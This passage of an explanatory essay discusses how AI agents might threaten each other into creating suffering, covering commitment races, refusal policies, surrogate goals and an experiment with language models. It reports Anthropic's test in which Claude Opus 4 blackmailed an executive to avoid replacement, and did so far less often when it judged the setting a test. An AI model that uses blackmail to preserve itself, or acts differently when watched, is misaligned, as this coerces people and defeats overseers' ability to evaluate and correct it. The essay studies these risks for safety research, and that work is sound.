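4. Agents will be able to bind themselves to threats more firmly than people can.
5. Some threats will fail to win compliance, and the threatener will carry them out.

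If all five are true, enormous suffering could follow even though no agent wanted it. DiGiovanni makes this point in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, arguing that AI systems that fail to reach a compromise may create suffering as a tactic, although the result is worse for all of them. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the fullest case for expecting conflict and stronger commitments. Clifton also expects that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the bargainers become more capable. Baumann explains why an agent's concern for others would attract threats, and the 2017 talk explains why creating suffering might take few resources.

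None of them gives a numerical probability for any premise. According to the talk, s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI, while DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. Both could be right, since DiGiovanni is referring only to the worst cases. But these judgements also cover suffering caused by accident, neglect or malice, so they don't show how likely threats are to cause it.

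An argument with five uncertain premises is also very sensitive to how confident one is in each. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, there would be a 33 per cent chance that all five were true. At 40 per cent each, the chance would be 1 per cent.

### Conflict, compassion and cheap suffering

Conflict needs at least two agents with power. Clifton accepts that a single dominant agent would seem to make conflict less likely, at least once it was dominant, but warns that researchers studying the balance of power between states have found no such simple rule. If one government or company gained a decisive lead early, threats between equals would matter much less.

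Current AI systems can make threats without being told to. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested models in a simulated office, where they read emails showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. One model, Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials. In another version, the same model used blackmail 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, but only 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was being tested. Such tests can show that a model is capable of making a threat and which details make one more likely. Because Anthropic built the scenario to leave few other options, the results don't show how often models would make threats in ordinary use.

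A threat to create suffering works only on an agent that wants to prevent suffering, either because it cares about suffering itself or because it acts on behalf of someone who does. Baumann gives the example of an AI system that controls valuable resources and has learned what humans want. Another system might try to extort those resources by threatening to do whatever would most violate human preferences, such as killing people. Most moral views hold that severe suffering is bad, so it would be surprising if no powerful agent cared about it. The more an agent cares, the larger the threatened harm, H, becomes, and the more a threatener can hope to get.

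It is less certain that a threatener could cause suffering with few resources. According to the 2017 talk, most present-day views in the philosophy of mind imply that artificial minds could suffer in principle, but DiGiovanni calls the question controversial. If they can't suffer, a threatener would have to hurt people or animals, which would be harder on such a scale.

Even if running a suffering mind needed only a little electricity, a threatener could still lose a lot by carrying out the threat. Clifton includes the risk of retaliation and legal action in what a threatener stands to lose. These potential losses restrain what a threatener demands. The threatener in the earlier example, who had to guess how much his targets would pay, demanded more and hurt more of them when he lost less by punishing them. If he lost nothing by it, half would refuse and suffer.

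### What agents could prove to each other

Software agents might be able to prove what they will do next, which people can rarely do. One agent could inspect another's code, or an agent could hand a decision to a successor built to follow fixed instructions. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that delegates to a smaller agent whose instructions others can audit.

Clifton asks when this kind of transparency would make conflict less likely, since it could also make conflict more likely. A country that watches its rival closely may notice it building a doomsday device and act before the device is ready. But transparency can also encourage commitments like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, which a driver has little reason to do unless the other driver can see it.

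The effect may depend on whether agents can verify each other's commitments or values first. In the example of the threatener who has to guess, nobody suffers if targets can't verify the threat, or if he knows exactly how much each would concede. Targets suffer when they can verify the threat but he can't tell how much they mind it. This situation may well arise before complete transparency, because a commitment can be a short program, while an agent's values may be much harder to read from its code.

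Agents could bind themselves to promises as well. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes an agent that cooperates only if the other is committed to the same rule. Two such agents could safely cooperate when each would otherwise gain by cheating. Clifton points out that enforceable contracts seem to have made people much richer, and that the law enforces only some commitments. A blackmailer usually can't ask a court to lock him up if he fails to carry out his threat. Technology that enforced every commitment would remove this protection.

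A target may believe a threat and still not yield. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in simulated crises. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and conflicts escalated faster when each side had reason to believe the other. This is some evidence against assuming that fewer threats will be carried out if threats are more credible. However, the models faced no real losses, and a simulation can't show how they would act if they did.

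### Races to commit

Agents that reason well should often be able to avoid a fight. Clifton, following Powell, suggests that two countries could use a computer simulation of their war to decide the winner, much as the rival claimants to a throne could toss a coin. In both cases the loser would have to accept the result, and advanced agents might be better able than kings to guarantee that they would.

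The agents would still have to reach such an agreement before either locked itself into a demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Verification takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done.

Suppose each AI commits at a random moment within a certain period, unless it has already verified that the other has committed. The chance that both commit depends on how long verification takes compared with that period.

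| Period in which they commit | Time needed to verify | Chance that both commit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 3 minutes | 10% |
| 60 minutes | 36 seconds | 2% |
| 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 75% |

Faster verification makes a clash much less likely if nothing else changes. But if each AI hurries to commit because the first to do so will get 60 per cent, the risk of a clash can rise again. If verification takes 36 seconds, a race lasting only six minutes would bring that risk back up to 19 per cent.

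The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why two AIs may reject the obvious remedy, which is for each to drop its demand if the other has made one too. An AI known to back down invites the other to demand more, so each may prefer a commitment without that exception.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who described these races in 2019, argued that agents might even want to commit before they had thought much. An agent that works out what others have committed to may find that giving way is its best option, while one that has already committed in ignorance can't be swayed by those commitments. If he is right, careful reasoning puts an agent at a disadvantage, because a hastier rival can commit while the agent is still thinking.

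### The case for never giving in

An agent could try to avoid the problem by refusing to give in to any threat. If others know it will refuse, they gain nothing by threatening it, so the threats should stop.

It is hard to explain why an agent should still refuse to give in once someone has threatened it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offered an answer in 2017 with functional decision theory. They argued that an agent should ask which way of deciding would have the best results, given that other people may already have predicted its decision. The more usual view is that an agent should choose the act with the best effects from now on.

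One of their examples is a blackmailer with a computer program that would publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once she starts the program, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She predicts perfectly what people will do and starts the program only if the victim would pay, so the demand reaches exactly those people who would pay.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2018 that being known as someone who refuses may be useful, but that a person who has received the demand does better to pay. This resembles Parfit's reply to Gauthier about nuclear retaliation, that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. Defenders of refusal answer that if the prediction is perfect, no one can be known as a refuser and still pay, because anyone who would pay on receiving the demand will receive it.

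Real threateners make mistakes, and some don't calculate at all. Suppose everyone who would pay receives the demand and loses $1,000. People who would refuse lose $1,000,000 whenever someone starts the program anyway. Refusing is cheaper only if that happens in fewer than one in a thousand cases. If the secret would do only $10,000 of damage, the threshold rises to one in ten. This comparison leaves out the further blackmail that paying may invite, which is a reason to refuse. Still, a policy of refusal that works well against ordinary extortion could be disastrous when the threatened suffering is vastly greater than the loss from complying.

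Baumann argues that threateners have a reason to hurt agents who adopt any measure that makes threats less profitable, to discourage others from adopting it. He doesn't think this settles the matter, and allows that a firm commitment not to give in might be valuable.

If a target decides to ignore threats, the threatener can reason in the same way and decide to make the threat regardless. Each hopes that the other will predict its decision and give way, so refusal can become another race to commit. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats even a resolution to follow a particular decision theory as a commitment.

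Agents that refuse threats also have to agree on what a threat is. Baumann thinks it is quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade. Two agents might each demand 60 per cent of a resource, regarding their own demand as fair and the other's as extortion. If both have committed to never yielding to extortion, they will fight. More intelligence may not resolve the disagreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that mistaken attitudes towards decision theory correct themselves. Later systems might inherit them from earlier ones or from their human designers.

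### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

A different proposal leaves threats possible but makes carrying them out harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first suggested it in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it the following year. A surrogate goal is an added goal that draws threats towards something harmless to the person an agent acts for. In Baumann's example, a woman comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A criminal who wants her money can then threaten to make the sphere instead of to kill her.

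*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a more ordinary case. Bob has an AI agent that makes business decisions for him. Alice tells it that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to take a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money as seriously as the threat to spend it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in.

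Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, leaving the market would cost him $150, and his departure would be worth $200 to Alice. Bob's agent, unsure whether Alice will carry out her threat, gives in 80 per cent of the time. She does carry it out whenever the agent refuses.

| Alice's threat | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 on hostile advertisements | $320 | $140 |
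| Burn $100 | $120 | $140 |

Bob saves $200 on average because a refusal no longer harms him. Alice loses nothing, so she has no reason to punish him for making the change. With these figures she also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, but Bob's agent could give her one by taking a threat to burn $95 as seriously as the threat involving the advertisements, which would raise her average gain to $141. Alternatively, Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to yield to the original threat, but he would then face more risk from someone who ignored the surrogate goal.

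The surrogate goal removes the harm done when threats fail, which is the harm that could become an s-risk. Alice can still drive Bob out of the market.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a change to how agents bargain "safe" if it makes them all better off whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on a fair division, which even advanced agents might fail to do, and none has to lower its demands.

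Another kind lets two agents reduce the damage if talks fail. Suppose they are negotiating over the values of a new AI that will succeed them, and one demands 50 per cent of the influence while the other demands 80. If they don't agree, both plan to seize power, and one will set off a doomsday device. They could keep their incompatible demands but promise in advance to fight without the device if the talks fail.

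### Whether rational agents would use them

Alice will change her threat only if she believes that Bob's agent has changed its goals. Baumann notes that an agent with a new surrogate goal has an incentive to hide it, since revealing the goal invites threats against it. He suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. A threatener able to simulate the agent could check the agent's goals itself. The scheme therefore needs some of the same transparency that would make threats more believable.

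Bob also has to choose a harmless act that is exactly as easy for Alice to threaten as the harmful one. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two main obstacles. His *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models the case in which only the threatener knows how much each act would hurt it, for example by damaging its reputation. If hostile advertisements would cost Alice an extra $50 in lost goodwill, burning money is the easier threat, and she has more reason to make a threat. If burning money would make her look ridiculous to her investors, she may go back to threatening the advertisements. Bob's agent can't correct for this if it doesn't know which is true.

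Making conflict less harmful could also make people bolder. If a failed negotiation no longer hurts Bob, he may tell his agent to hold out for more, and Alice may therefore refuse to recognise the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the order of decisions may matter here. An agent that already has the surrogate goal regards burned money as a real loss, so it won't take extra risks, but someone who sets the demands before adding the goal has no such reason to be careful. If this is right, agents may have to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments.

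Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar idea, doubted that an agent would keep a surrogate goal. Once the woman truly cares about the platinum sphere, she has reason to protect it with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about it so that nobody can use it to threaten her. Baumann replies that she could also make herself care about keeping her new goals, but he admits this may not be a satisfactory solution.

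Oesterheld himself has pointed out a further gap in the case for safe Pareto improvements. Even if everyone does better under the improvement than under their usual strategies, they might still prefer another strategy. Later work tries to close this gap with conditional commitments, but it relies on assumptions that the Center on Long-Term Risk wants to relax or understand better.

The Center on Long-Term Risk nevertheless expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, though it says this is arguably not overwhelmingly likely. Its main worry is that people or earlier AIs will mistakenly rule out these improvements. For example, a developer might reasonably forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, no human could approve a surrogate goal, so the AI could not adopt one.

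### A test with language models

In April 2026 Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an entry in its business directory. In the alternative version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They aimed to make a language model exactly as likely to give in to the second threat as it had originally been to the first.

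They tried four methods:

- They gave the model written instructions explaining surrogate goals.
- They fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on examples of the right responses.
- They split the task into three steps. The model first decided whether a threat involved burning money, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version.
- They used the same three steps, but with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

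The three steps took place in separate conversations. The model that made the final decision was given only an ordinary threat, so it couldn't refuse on the grounds that burned money would harm nobody.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step method close behind. Written instructions alone did much worse. GPT-3.5 was an exception, refusing to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

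A surrogate goal should affect only how an agent responds to threats, so the researchers also tested models in 1,216 other situations where they could stop money from burning. With the three-step method, the chance that a model would step in changed by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. It changed by about 9 points with fine-tuning, and by more than 10 when models had only the written instructions and could not reason before answering. Those instructions also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 did as well as before. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

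In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to serious ones. The researchers therefore also rewrote the models' instructions until the models gave in to some serious threats and fewer pointless ones. As a result, the findings show how closely a model can copy one response in another situation, but they are poor evidence of how models respond to extortion without such instructions.

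The models were also old by the time the paper appeared. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the other models they name, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from the same period. Newer models might follow the written instructions better, or might infer in the final step that the threat is a translation.

The experiment also had no real threatener. Each scenario supplied the threat, and the model could only give in or refuse, so the experiment could not show whether Alice would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest letting other agents try to extract resources with both kinds of threat and measuring how much they get.
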